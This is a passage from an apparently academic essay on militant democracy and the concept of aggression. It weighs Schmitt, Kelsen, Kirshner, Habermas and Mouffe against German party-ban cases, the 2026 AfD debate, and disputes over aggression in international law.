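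His warning soon came true. In March 1933 the Nazis and their allies passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and in July the cabinet prohibited all other parties. It is less clear that they did this legally, since they obtained the two-thirds majority the act required after arresting the Communist deputies or driving them into hiding. A constitution neutral between all political aims could still have forbidden them to imprison their opponents. Schmitt leaves out this possibility when he presents the choice as one between a protected core and suicide.

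Schmitt's solution also runs into the problem he raised, because somebody has to decide which parties are loyal. If the governing party decides, its rivals no longer have an equal chance. If an independent body decides, it has power over parliament, and Schmitt doubted that the result would still be parliamentary government. In 1932 he relied on President Hindenburg to save the state. But a president also has all three advantages of office, and in January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

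### Kelsen's reply

Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian jurist who helped write his country's 1920 constitution and served on its constitutional court, thought that judges should guard the constitution. Schmitt had argued that a judge's proper role is to apply a definite norm to the facts, so a court that decides what a vague constitutional clause means is making political choices. Kelsen replied in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* (1931) that all judges make such choices, because a statute leaves room for several decisions. Judges differ from legislators only in having less room, and if discretion disqualified constitutional judges, it would disqualify every other judge too. Kelsen thought a president would be a worse guardian, because constitutional disputes are often about the actions of the president and the government, and nobody should judge their own case.

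Kelsen accepts Schmitt's premise that norms do not settle every case, but denies that only a sovereign can decide the cases they leave open. Judges must wait for someone to bring a case, hear both sides and give reasons, whereas a president can act whenever he sees fit. But a court depends on others to obey it and not interfere with it. Kelsen knew this from experience, having lost his seat when the Austrian government reorganised the constitutional court in 1930.

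Kelsen was much less willing than Schmitt to restrict parties. In *Defence of Democracy* (1932) he wrote that a democracy which maintains itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy, and that democrats must stay loyal to their flag even while the ship is sinking. But this argument covers only movements with majority support, so it doesn't settle how a government should treat a violent party with a tenth of the vote. In a later lecture, *What Is Justice?*, he said that a democratic government may use force to prevent its violent overthrow, but admitted that it can be hard to tell where spreading an idea ends and preparing a coup begins.

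The argument is incomplete even for hostile majorities. A majority that abolishes elections takes the vote away from the minority, from later generations and from those of its own supporters who change their minds. Respect for majorities does not obviously require letting one majority prevent all later ones. Kelsen's argument is stronger on the practical question of who would stop such a majority, since a government without popular support would have to rule by force for as long as the majority remained hostile.

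### Prussia against the Reich

A 1932 lawsuit over Prussia, which contained about three-fifths of Germany's population, tested these theories. The Social Democrat Otto Braun had led Prussia's government for most of the republic's existence. That April, the outgoing Prussian parliament changed its rules so that a new minister-president would need an absolute majority. Braun's coalition then lost the election. The Nazis and Communists held a majority between them but would not govern together, so Braun's cabinet stayed on as a caretaker.

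On 20 July, Hindenburg issued a decree under Article 48 that made the conservative chancellor, Franz von Papen, commissioner for Prussia. Papen then removed Braun and his interior minister. The national government, known as the Reich, claimed that Prussia had neglected its duties to the Reich, above all by being too soft on the Communists, and that street fighting had endangered public security. Three days before the decree, 18 people had died when a Nazi march through Altona turned into a gun battle. Prussia's defenders answered that Papen himself had encouraged the violence by lifting a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers. Prussia took the Reich to the constitutional tribunal in Leipzig, where Schmitt was one of the Reich's lawyers.

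On 25 October the tribunal found that Prussia had not neglected its duties. It accepted that security was in danger, and held that the president could temporarily transfer the ministers' powers to a commissioner but could not depose them. The ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the chamber of the states. In practice, Papen still controlled the police and the administration, which left Braun's cabinet in office with little power.

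The judges applied a vague emergency clause to the president and found that he had overstepped it, which Schmitt thought no court could properly do. They treated the alleged breach of duty as a question with a right answer, but left the president wide discretion over the threat to security. Schmitt's account of the advantages of holding office also fits the case well. The Reich could enforce its decree at once, and in July the tribunal had refused to issue an interim order against it. By October, Papen had replaced many senior officials and police chiefs. An interim order would have removed much of this advantage, so the failure came from how the judges used their powers as well as from the limits of what courts can do.

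### Party bans under the Basic Law

The exiled German political scientist Karl Loewenstein introduced the term "militant democracy" in 1937. He argued that fascists were using democratic rights to take power, and that democracies had to restrict those rights to survive. The Basic Law contains several of his precautions. Article 79 rules out any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, and Article 21 permits party bans. The constitution therefore has the protected core that Schmitt had demanded, guarded by a court as Kelsen had proposed.

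Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) quotes the central clause of Article 21, under which parties are unconstitutional if, by their aims or their adherents' behaviour, they seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government can apply for a ban, and only the Constitutional Court can impose one. Six of the eight judges in the responsible senate have to agree. These rules are precise about who can act, but the applicants decide whether to apply, and the judges have to work out what "seek" and "free democratic basic order" mean.

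The court has banned two parties. In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party. Its judgment listed the elements of the free democratic basic order, including equal chances for all parties. The court was therefore denying one party an equal chance in order to protect the equal chance of the others, much as Schmitt had recommended. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party of Germany, which had won 2.2 per cent of the vote at the previous federal election. It held that a party can be unconstitutional even if it has no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. When communists founded a new party in 1968, the clause was unchanged, but the government had changed its policy towards the communist East and chose to leave the party alone.

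The next attempt came in 2001, when all three bodies applied to ban the far-right National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD). The case collapsed in 2003. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, attributes the collapse mainly to the intelligence services' informants in the party's upper ranks. If state agents help to lead a party, judges cannot tell how far its aims are its own. The Bundesrat applied again in 2013 after the authorities had withdrawn their informants from the leadership.

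The Federal Constitutional Court unanimously rejected this application in January 2017. Its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) narrow the protected order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party does not lose its protection for holding hostile opinions unless it also works systematically towards its goals. The danger need not be concrete yet, but there must be "specific and weighty indications" that the party could succeed. Such indications include violence and a local "atmosphere of fear" that deters other people from taking part in politics.

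In *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the Federal Constitutional Court found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and worked systematically towards one. But it also found that the party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any federal or state parliament, and that the other parties refused to form coalitions with it. The court saw no successful attempt by the party to dominate a place except in the tiny village of Jamel, which it called a special case. It therefore held that the party was not "seeking", in the constitutional sense, to abolish the basic order, and expressly gave up its contrary standard of 1956.

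Two groups of judges read the same verb and disagreed about whether the state may ban a party that has no chance of succeeding. The wording does not settle this, so both used discretion. Both gave reasons that others can assess, and the 2017 reasons are better because banning a party that cannot succeed protects nobody. The new standard also limits later applicants. For example, they can cite a party's resemblance to the Nazi party as evidence of hostile aims, though that alone is not enough for a ban. But the Federal Constitutional Court declined to add a separate proportionality test, so judges cannot spare a party that meets the criteria on the ground that a ban would be excessive. This leaves more of the decision to the politicians who choose whether to apply for a ban.

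Schuldt, in *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, describes the NPD as anti-constitutional but not unconstitutional. Parliament soon amended the Basic Law so that the Federal Constitutional Court can exclude such parties from public funding whatever their chances of success. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years.

### The AfD at the end of 2026

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) could hardly escape a ban in the same way as the NPD, because it has millions of voters and won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. The state parliament is due to vote on 8 December on whether to make Ulrich Siegmund the AfD's first minister-president. A trial would probably depend on the party's aims and on whether its most radical politicians represent it. Under the 2017 judgment, the statements of leading officials generally count as the party's own,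 but those of ordinary members count only if the party has approved or condoned them.

In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence service classified the whole AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation, and the party sued. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's urgent application on 26 February 2026 and that the hearing in the main case begins on 10 March 2027. The Cologne court thus restrained the executive before reaching a final decision, which the tribunal in Leipzig had refused to do in July 1932.

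Lawyers disagree about whether a case to ban the AfD would succeed. An expert report rated the chances of an application as good (Abendzeitung, *Gutachten*, 2026). More than a thousand jurists demanded immediate proceedings in an open letter (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the idea unwise and said it had no chance (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026). Such disagreement is normal in hard cases. It suggests that the standard leaves the judges considerable discretion, but not that all answers would be equally good.

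Politicians have even more discretion. Several Social Democrats want to prepare an application to ban the AfD. The conservative interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, would rather defeat the party by governing well, and many of his colleagues want to wait for the court in Cologne, although nothing in Article 21 requires them to. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* (2026) records a proposal by Cem Özdemir, the Green minister-president of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, to proceed only against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, starting with four eastern state branches. According to *Özdemir will AfD-Verbotsprüfung ohne Berliner Linken-Stimmen* (2026), Özdemir does not want the deciding votes to come from a Berlin government led by the Left Party. His reservation is purely political, since Berlin's votes in the Bundesrat legally count like any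 other state's. *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the state and federal interior ministers met in Hamburg in early December and agreed on no joint steps.

All these people belong to parties that compete with the AfD for votes. This does not show they are acting in bad faith, and many of them think an application would hurt their own side. Markus Söder, who leads Bavaria's conservatives, has warned that it could turn the party into a martyr. In a May poll of 1,000 people, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one. The 2017 standard also makes an application hard to time, because the court will not ban a party while it is small, and banning it once it is large enough to be dangerous deprives millions of voters of the party they chose.

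Those in office have also changed other rules. The interior ministers used to decide unanimously, but 13 of the 16 states can now outvote the rest. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Bundestag has approved a reform that lets the federal authorities restrict intelligence cooperation with a state if there are signs that it would seriously harm "overridingly important security interests". The terms are vague, and the present government will interpret them first. Schmitt would have recognised the pattern, though the federal authorities have obvious reasons to keep secrets about extremists from a minister whose party the service is watching. The new voting rule applies to every party, and Dobrindt said he had a possible left-wing minister from Berlin in mind too.

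### Whether the choice of enemies is arbitrary

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), argue that choosing the enemies of democracy is irreducibly arbitrary. A democratic vote cannot settle who belongs to the people, because one must already know who may vote. Drawing on Schmitt, they add that a general rule cannot settle it either, because somebody has to apply the rule. They conclude that militant democracy lets those in power exclude their opponents at will, and so may increase the danger of authoritarian government it is meant to reduce.

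The danger is real, as any government can call its critics enemies of democracy. But the argument about who may vote applies only loosely to Germany. When the court bans a party, its supporters lose a great deal, but they remain citizens and part of the people, and they can vote for other parties or found a new one with different aims. The argument about applying rules concludes too quickly that the choice is arbitrary if no rule settles the matter. The judges who spared the NPD despised its aims, by their own account, but let it continue because the evidence did not meet their standard. An arbitrary power to exclude enemies is unlikely to have produced that result. The decision to apply for a ban comes closer to what Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman describe, since politicians make it about a rival and no legal standard determines when they must act.

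Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) limits the discretion by starting from the rights of antidemocrats. In Kirshner's view, people who reject democracy still have a legitimate interest in taking part in political life. The state may restrict their participation only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, not to create a society of committed democrats. Even a justified restriction does some moral harm, for which democrats have to take responsibility. Some cases are fairly clear under this principle. A party whose members frighten their neighbours away from the polls has forfeited some of its freedom, while a party that merely campaigns for a dictatorship has not, or at least not yet. The principle is harder to apply to a party that behaves peacefully until it wins, because a state that has to wait for an actual violation may be unable to act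 until the party controls the police.

This is the legal revolution that Schmitt feared, and Benjamin Schupmann builds on his concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Schupmann's *Carl Schmitt's State and Constitutional Theory* (2017) among the works that separate Schmitt's analysis of Weimar from his support for the Nazis. Schupmann takes up Schmitt's distinction between a constitution's basic commitments and the details that a majority may amend. In *Democracy despite Itself* (2024), he uses it to defend unamendable liberal and democratic rights, restrictions on parties that attack them, and a guardian to enforce both.

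Schmitt's argument gives Schupmann a reason to protect some constitutional core, but no reason to choose basic rights as that core. The same argument would support entrenching any constitution, including one with an established church or a single ruling party. Schupmann therefore needs an independent defence of basic rights, which would also help to decide who counts as an enemy. If the core is meant to let everyone take part in politics as an equal, then the test is whether a party would take this away from others, which is a question of fact even though a judge can get it wrong.

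## Who counts as an aggressor

Schmitt argued for more than twenty years against rules that exclude only aggressors, which are about the most modest limit a tolerant order can have. Such a rule seems to assume much less than a ban on a party, which a state can justify only with some account of the democracy it is protecting. The federation of river towns, for example, lets its members believe what they like and govern themselves as they like, as long as they leave one another alone. But Schmitt argued that nobody can call an act aggression without first assuming a division of land and rights, so a ban on attack favours those who are satisfied with that division. He added that someone has to judge who attacked whom, and that states stop observing limits in war once they regard the enemy as a criminal.

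### The enemy as an equal

Schmitt preferred an older European law of war to the ban on aggression, and described it most fully in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950). In his account, from the rise of the sovereign state until the First World War, every European sovereign could go to war on its own judgement. Each belligerent was a *justus hostis*, a lawful enemy, regardless of which side had the better cause. Schmitt likened such a war to a duel, which is fair if both men follow the rules, whoever was right in the quarrel.

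The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Schmitt thought this kept wars small. Governments could make peace without settling who was to blame. Other states could take either side to restore the balance, or stay out. And because each army recognised the other as fighting lawfully, both could accept strict rules about how to fight, including protections for civilians.

After 1919 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, began to replace this law with what Schmitt called a "discriminating" concept of war. He lectured on the change to Nazi jurists in Munich in October 1937 and published the lecture in 1938. Timothy Nunan summarises it in his introduction to Schmitt's *Writings on War* (2011). Schmitt objected that the League claimed the authority to decide which side was right and to bind every other state to its decision. Neutrality then became indefensible, because nobody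 may be neutral towards a crime. Wars that the League approved of became "interventions", the League's opponents became criminals or terrorists, and a war on which it took no position, such as Japan's invasion of Manchuria, had no legal status.

Nunan notes that the older law covered only Christian princes and those who, like the Ottoman sultan, met a comparable standard of civilisation. Overseas, European states took land from peoples they did not recognise as equals, and Schmitt came to think that these colonies had helped keep Europeans from fighting one another. Algerian villagers at war with a French column did not have the rights of a lawful enemy. The order Schmitt preferred therefore also depended on deciding whom to exclude, and it excluded far more people than a ban on aggression does.

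Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt wanted to limit war at all. Burchard (2004), in *Puzzles and Solutions*, reports the legal scholar Robert Howse's view that separating war from morality removes every moral restraint on it. Burchard finds support for this view in *The Concept of the Political*, but also evidence against it in passages where Schmitt warns that wars for moral goals tend towards the destruction of the enemy. The reading that Schmitt wanted to limit war fits *The Nomos of the Earth* better. Even on that reading, he can ask states not to judge each other's causes but cannot do without moral judgement of how they fight, because the duty to spare civilians is a moral requirement too.

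### The division that comes first

Suppose the upstream town took a meadow from its neighbour by force a generation before the federation existed. One night the neighbour's men cross the fence and drive the herdsmen off. Whether they are attacking or taking back their own land depends on who owns the meadow. The rule against attack doesn't determine who owns it or how far back to look when deciding.

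Schmitt built a general theory on this point. He traced the Greek word *nomos*, usually translated as "law", to a verb meaning to take, divide and pasture, and argued that every legal order begins when a group takes land and shares it out. Only then can anyone own a field or trespass on it. The same argument can be made without Schmitt or his etymology. In 1923 the American lawyer Robert Hale pointed out that property owners in a supposedly free market also rely on force, because the police enforce their property rights. A hungry man who grabs a loaf seems to be the aggressor only because the law has already given the loaf to the baker.

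Applying the UN's definition of aggression also requires already knowing which states exist and where their borders run. Article 1 of General Assembly Resolution 3314, from 1974, defines aggression as armed force against "the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another State". The drafters could not agree on statehood and borders for the remaining colonies. In Article 7 they preserved the right of peoples under colonial rule to "struggle" for independence, without specifying whether those peoples could use arms.

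Arguments about aggression often turn into arguments about who has legal title to the territory. When Indian troops took Goa in 1961, India told the Security Council that Portugal had held the territory by conquest since the sixteenth century, and that a country cannot commit aggression against its own people. A Soviet veto blocked a Western resolution calling on India to withdraw. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, it said that Britain had seized them in 1833. This time the Council demanded that Argentina withdraw, but it did not decide who owned the islands.

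The Council's answer to Argentina suggests a solution, which is that a ban on force can protect whoever is in peaceful possession and leave ownership to negotiation or a court. Similarly, in many countries an owner whose neighbour has long occupied a field must sue for it and may not take it back by force. In a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, the General Assembly forbade the use of force across armistice lines but left each side's claims about those lines intact. On this approach, the men who cross the fence are aggressors even if the meadow is rightfully theirs, and calling them aggressors does not make the upstream town the owner.

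Lawyers still disagree about when possession becomes peaceful. In 2020 Azerbaijan recaptured land in and around Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s, although almost every state regarded it as Azerbaijani. Dapo Akande and Antonios Tzanakopoulos argued that a state may defend itself for as long as an occupation lasts. Tom Ruys and Felipe Rodríguez Silvestre thought that the right lapses once the situation has become stable, because otherwise states could justify going to war over any long-standing dispute. A fixed deadline would end the disagreement. Nobody could show that twenty years was a better limit than fifteen, but the same is true of time limits in domestic law, which people accept.

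Even when a settler fences an empty valley, who counts as the aggressor depends on who already had a right to use it. Suppose shepherds from two towns have driven their flocks through the valley every summer without building anything. If seasonal grazing gives them a right to the land, the settler has shut them out of their own pasture. If it does not, they are the aggressors when they pull down his fence. Calling the valley unclaimed therefore decides the case in the settler's favor, and calling resources in space unclaimed would raise the same question.

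European governments usually decided in their own favour whether land was free to take, and courts have since reviewed some of those decisions. The International Court of Justice advised in 1975 that Western Sahara had not been ownerless when Spain colonised it, because its peoples, though largely nomadic, had chiefs and a political organisation. In 1992, in the *Mabo* case, the High Court of Australia rejected the idea that Australia had belonged to nobody, and recognised native title to land. Both courts assessed the kind of original taking that Schmitt places before all law, and their reasons did not depend on who had won. But the Australian court declined to question British sovereignty, on which its own authority rested. Schmitt therefore has a much stronger case about the original claim to sovereignty than about the law that followed from it.

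### Whom a ban on attack favours

If a ban on force protects existing possessions, it most benefits those who have the most. Schmitt was thinking of the Treaty of Versailles. Germany had annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, and Schmitt points out (page 73) that when France recovered it half a century later, the victors called this a "disannexation" that undid an injustice. Within ten years, they had joined in renouncing war as a way to change any other borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt saw the new law as little more than a device for branding any violent German revision of the peace as illegal. The Japanese diplomat Matsuoka Yōsuke reportedly made the same complaint about Asia, saying that the Western powers had taught Japan to play poker, won most of the chips, and then declared the game immoral.

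A ban on force also favours those who can get their way without it. Schmitt predicts that those who hold economic power will regard any attempt to change the situation by other means as violence and crime (pages 77–78). They can still cut off credit and raw materials and call these measures peaceful. He cites a 1921 League resolution that listed cutting off a civilian population's food as an economic sanction (page 79).

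Resolution 3314 partly supports Schmitt. Under Article 3, the "blockade of the ports or coasts of a State" by another state's armed forces is an act of aggression. A refusal to trade is not, even if it causes as much hunger. Several governments tried and failed to have economic aggression included in the definition. Landlocked countries obtained only an accompanying statement that the definition did not justify closing their routes to the sea. By this standard, if one town dams a river and the town downstream breaks the dam, only the second town has committed an attack.

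There are good reasons to count only armed force as aggression. Bombs kill immediately and provoke retaliation, and a definition that included economic pressure would let a government respond to a tariff with an invasion. But the narrower definition is still not neutral between rich and poor states, and a federation that adopts it owes the downstream town another way to get its water back.

The old right to go to war favoured strong states. The American law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, who defend the outlawing of war in *The Internationalists* (2017), stress that under the older law a victor could keep what it conquered and enforce a treaty signed under threat of force. A weak state with a just grievance gained nothing from a right to fight. The ban favours states that already hold territory, which in 1919 were largely the same strong states. Even so, a small country that has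 little except its borders is much better off under the ban.

How unfair the ban on aggression is depends on whether the dissatisfied can change anything peacefully. Article 19 of the League of Nations Covenant let the Assembly advise members to reconsider outdated treaties, but the Assembly never revised a treaty that way. After 1945, though, dozens of colonies gained independence without fighting a war for it. The Germans who resented Versailles had a stronger case against the League's ban than a similar movement would have against a ban with a working procedure for revision.

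### Who judges the attack

In the Kellogg Pact of 1928, governments condemned war as a solution to disputes and renounced it as a tool of national policy. Schmitt thought this changed less than it seemed to, because states' reservations determined what the pact actually forbade (pages 50–51). Britain's reservations covered its national honour and territories such as Egypt, France's covered self-defence, and each sovereign state decided for itself whether its own applied. He concluded that nobody can outlaw war as such, only particular states and peoples, who thereby become the enemy.

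The UN Charter answers with a norm of competence of the kind that constitutions contain: the Security Council determines whether there has been an act of aggression. The General Assembly wrote Resolution 3314 to guide it. Under Article 2, striking first is evidence of aggression, but the Council may still decide that a finding of aggression would not be justified. In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court added Article 8 bis to its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, so that the court could try political and military leaders for aggression. It takes over the list of acts from Resolution 3314 but requires a breach of the Charter that is "manifest" by its "character, gravity and scale". Both texts leave a good deal to judgement:

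| Words of the text | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|
| "in contravention of the Charter" (Resolution 3314, Article 2) | Whether the first use of force was lawful, for instance as self-defence |
| "prima facie evidence" (Resolution 3314, Article 2) | Whether anything outweighs the fact of having struck first |
| "other relevant circumstances" (Resolution 3314, Article 2) | Which facts matter besides the order of events |
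| "sufficient gravity" (Resolution 3314, Article 2) | Whether the incident was too minor to count |
| "manifest violation" (Article 8 bis) | Whether the breach is clear and serious enough to convict a leader |

The words "in contravention of the Charter" make Article 2 partly circular, since the first use of force is evidence of aggression only if it was already unlawful. This matters most for pre-emptive strikes. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether that includes an attack about to begin. Those who think it does often cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

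In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Israel had clearly struck first, but it maintained that Egypt had begun the war by closing the straits. Egypt replied that the straits were its own territorial waters, so the question of who had attacked once again depended on who owned the territory. The Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn Israel and never named an aggressor. But when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Council condemned the attack unanimously. Any Iraqi bomb was still years away, while in 1967 a hostile army had been at Israel's border. The 1981 attack therefore fails Webster's standard fairly clearly, but it is debatable whether the 1967 attack meets it.

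The Security Council is a poor judge of aggression because its permanent members can veto resolutions on their own conduct. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, which it had described as self-defence. The General Assembly then condemned Russia's "aggression" by 141 votes to 5. Schmitt's theory implies that other states could not judge Russia's case against its own view of it, but they did, although the veto stopped the Council from acting. Similarly, the International Criminal Court cannot try citizens of states outside the Rome Statute for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case, and the United States, Russia and China are outside the Statute and can veto a referral. Schmitt would say that the real decision lies with those who hold the veto, but the veto is better evidence of who escapes punishment than of who is an aggressor.

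Article 8 bis does reduce the judges' discretion in one useful way, because it requires a manifest breach and so keeps them from convicting anyone in a case like that of 1967. The same requirement also lets leaders who launch wars of doubtful legality go free. The Elements of Crimes, which guide the judges, describe "manifest" as "an objective qualification", so a leader cannot escape conviction by sincerely believing that the war was legal.

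### The enemy as a criminal

Schmitt's most serious charge concerns what happens to those judged to be aggressors. He warns that people who fight in the name of humanity make outlaws of their enemies. In a footnote, he recalls that the jurist Samuel Pufendorf approved of Francis Bacon's remark that nature itself had proscribed certain peoples, such as the American Indians, because they ate human flesh. He adds that the Indians of North America were then exterminated. As morality advances, he suggests, lesser offences might be enough to outlaw a people, perhaps one day even being unable to pay its debts (pages 54–55).

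In his later works, Schmitt argues that if one side in a war counts as a criminal, its soldiers do not seem to deserve the same rights as those who are stopping them, and other states may not stay neutral. Peace can no longer be a compromise, because one punishes criminals rather than bargaining with them. *The Nomos of the Earth* adds that a power with far superior weapons, such as bombers, will be tempted to take its superiority as proof that its cause is just.

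These effects are possible but not inevitable. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg held in the Hostages case that an occupying army has the same duties whether or not its invasion was legal. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies the Conventions' protections to both sides regardless of who began the war. Calling a state an aggressor does not rule out negotiation either. The General Assembly found in 1951 that China had engaged in aggression in Korea, and two years later the UN commander signed an armistice with the Chinese.

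In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are not the moral equals of those who resist them. Yet he thinks the law should continue to treat both alike, because each side believes its cause is just and would otherwise deny protection to the other. This is close to Schmitt's case for treating enemies as equals, though it supports only equal rules for fighting, not an equal right to start a war.

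Historical evidence does not support Schmitt's view well either. The First World War began under the law he admired, yet Britain's blockade starved hundreds of thousands of German civilians. In the Second World War, more than three million Soviet prisoners died in the hands of a German government that had rejected the discriminating concept of war, so contempt for the enemy evidently has other sources. Some evidence does support him, however. In 2002 the United States denied prisoner-of-war status to the men it held at Guantánamo Bay, calling them unlawful combatants. The Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi (2006) considers how Schmitt's account would apply to the Western wars in Kosovo and Iraq. On that account, the Cold War might have delayed a full moralisation of international politics until the Soviet Union was gone.

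In a 1995 essay on Kant's idea of perpetual peace, Habermas agrees with Schmitt that governments become dangerous when they apply moral judgements directly to their enemies. But he thinks Schmitt confuses moral condemnation with law. Unlike a moral crusader, who answers to nobody, a court has to name the offence in advance, presume the accused innocent, hear a defence and weigh the evidence, and even a convicted person keeps some rights. Habermas therefore wants to turn relations between states into a legal order, in which trials would replace moral crusades.

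The Guantánamo case fits this argument fairly well, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to a prisoner there. Schmitt's own conduct fits it too. In a 1945 legal opinion for the defence of the industrialist Friedrich Flick, he used the principle that there is no crime and no punishment without a law to argue against punishing people for a war of aggression. This was a reasonable objection to a retroactive charge, and only someone facing a court can make it. It does not apply to Article 8 bis, which covers only future wars.

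Habermas's reply works best for a defendant who is already on trial. Before any trial, bombing or an embargo may harm conscripts and families whom nobody has accused of anything. In 1999 he defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which the Security Council had not authorised. He argued that it anticipated a legal order that did not yet exist, but warned that it must not become the rule. NATO was nonetheless acting as accuser, judge and police at once, as Schmitt said such powers would. Until there is an independent court whose orders states obey, the accused side needs rules of war that bind both sides equally more than it needs criminal procedure.

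Hathaway and Shapiro argue instead that enforcement need not mean war. States can refuse to recognise a conquest and shut the conqueror out of trade and other forms of cooperation, which they call "outcasting". They calculate that the average state could expect to be conquered about once in a human lifetime before 1928, but only once or twice in a thousand years after 1948. Nuclear weapons and American power must explain some of this, so the figures do not prove that the ban caused the change. They are still evidence against Schmitt's prediction that the ban would make wars more total. His worry about hunger as a "peaceful" weapon still applies to outcasting, and the sensible response is to exempt food and medicine.

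### The use Schmitt made of the argument

Critics also object, correctly, that the argument served German expansion. In June 1938 the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, thanked Schmitt for putting the German position so convincingly. In 1939 Schmitt proposed a *Großraum*, or "great space", in which Germany would lead central and eastern Europe and outside powers would have no right to intervene. His model was the Monroe Doctrine, in which the United States had warned European monarchies to stay out of the Americas. That April, after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia, President Roosevelt asked Hitler to promise not to attack a long list of countries. Hitler replied that Germany was claiming a similar doctrine for Europe. Nunan considers it unclear how the idea came to be in the speech.

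*Der Niedergang des europäischen Völkerrechts in Carl Schmitts Nomos der Erde* (2023) connects Schmitt's support for Nazi foreign policy with his belief that Versailles had destabilised the European order of sovereign states. *The Nomos of the Earth* came out only in 1950, when that support was an embarrassment, and *Reading Schmitt geopolitically* warns against reading it in isolation from his earlier writings. Koskenniemi observes that much of the book's history is commonplace among mainstream historians, so it is not mere propaganda. But the earlier writings reveal an inconsistency. Schmitt had said that a people which lets others name its enemies is no longer politically free, yet the smaller nations of his great space could hardly have named Germany as their enemy. He also kept the idea of an aggressor. Because he had redrawn the boundary around Germany's sphere, a British or American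 force that came to Poland's aid would have been the intruder.

### Arbitrary or contestable

Schmitt is right that "aggressor" has no meaning without a baseline, a prior view of who holds what. But the category is arbitrary only if every baseline is as good as every other. One can test a verdict by checking whether it holds under different baselines, including the one the accused has relied on. Iraq justified its annexation of Kuwait in 1990 by saying that Kuwait had once belonged to the Ottoman province of Basra. But Iraq had recognised Kuwait's independence in 1963, so it was the aggressor even by a standard it had accepted. In August 1939 the SS faked a Polish raid on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, which would have been pointless if people could not tell an attack from a defence by looking at the facts.

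Other verdicts depend on who had a right to the land. India's capture of Goa in 1961 looks like aggression if four centuries of possession count, and like liberation if colonial conquest never gives title. In such cases a tribunal has to justify its judgment about the land as well as about the use of force, and some of those who lose will continue to reject its reasons. The federation therefore cannot claim that it takes no position beyond excluding aggressors. It also needs a register of who holds what, a court that can correct the register, and a way for a town to recover a stolen meadow without force. The rule against aggression may still keep the peace on its own, but a town that loses its membership for retaking its own land can fairly complain that it is being punished again for having lost the earlier war.

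## Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies

Mouffe agrees with Schmitt that no institution will ever remove the possibility of enmity, but she thinks democratic institutions can turn most enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas without denying each other's right to defend them. She calls a struggle between enemies antagonism and a struggle between adversaries agonism, after the Greek word for a contest. For example, a town that loses its case over a stolen meadow can act as an adversary by staying in the federation and campaigning for a different ruling, or as an enemy by taking up arms. Mouffe wants a political order in which opponents usually act as adversaries.

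### From difference to enmity

Mouffe distinguishes "the political", the antagonism that can arise in any human relationship, from "politics", the practices and institutions with which people try to live together despite that antagonism. For example, a parliament is part of politics, and the hostility that would break out if its members stopped trusting it is part of the political.

Mouffe uses the idea of a constitutive outside to explain why such hostility is always possible. In *Le politique et la dynamique des passions*, Mouffe (2003) credits the term to Henry Staten, who coined it with reference to themes in Jacques Derrida's philosophy. A word gets its meaning from its contrast with other words, as "upstream" does from "downstream". Mouffe applies this to groups. People can think of themselves as "we" only by distinguishing themselves from a "they", so the outsiders help make the group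 what it is.

The contrast can be peaceful. The river towns may think of themselves as valley people because there are hill people above them, and still trade with the hills for centuries. Enmity begins when the valley people start to see the hill people as a threat to their identity or existence. Any difference between the two, whether of religion, language or wealth, can then lead to antagonism. Since every group needs such a contrast, Mouffe concludes that no society can permanently rule out enmity. Here she goes further than Schmitt, who admitted that a completely pacified world was conceivable.

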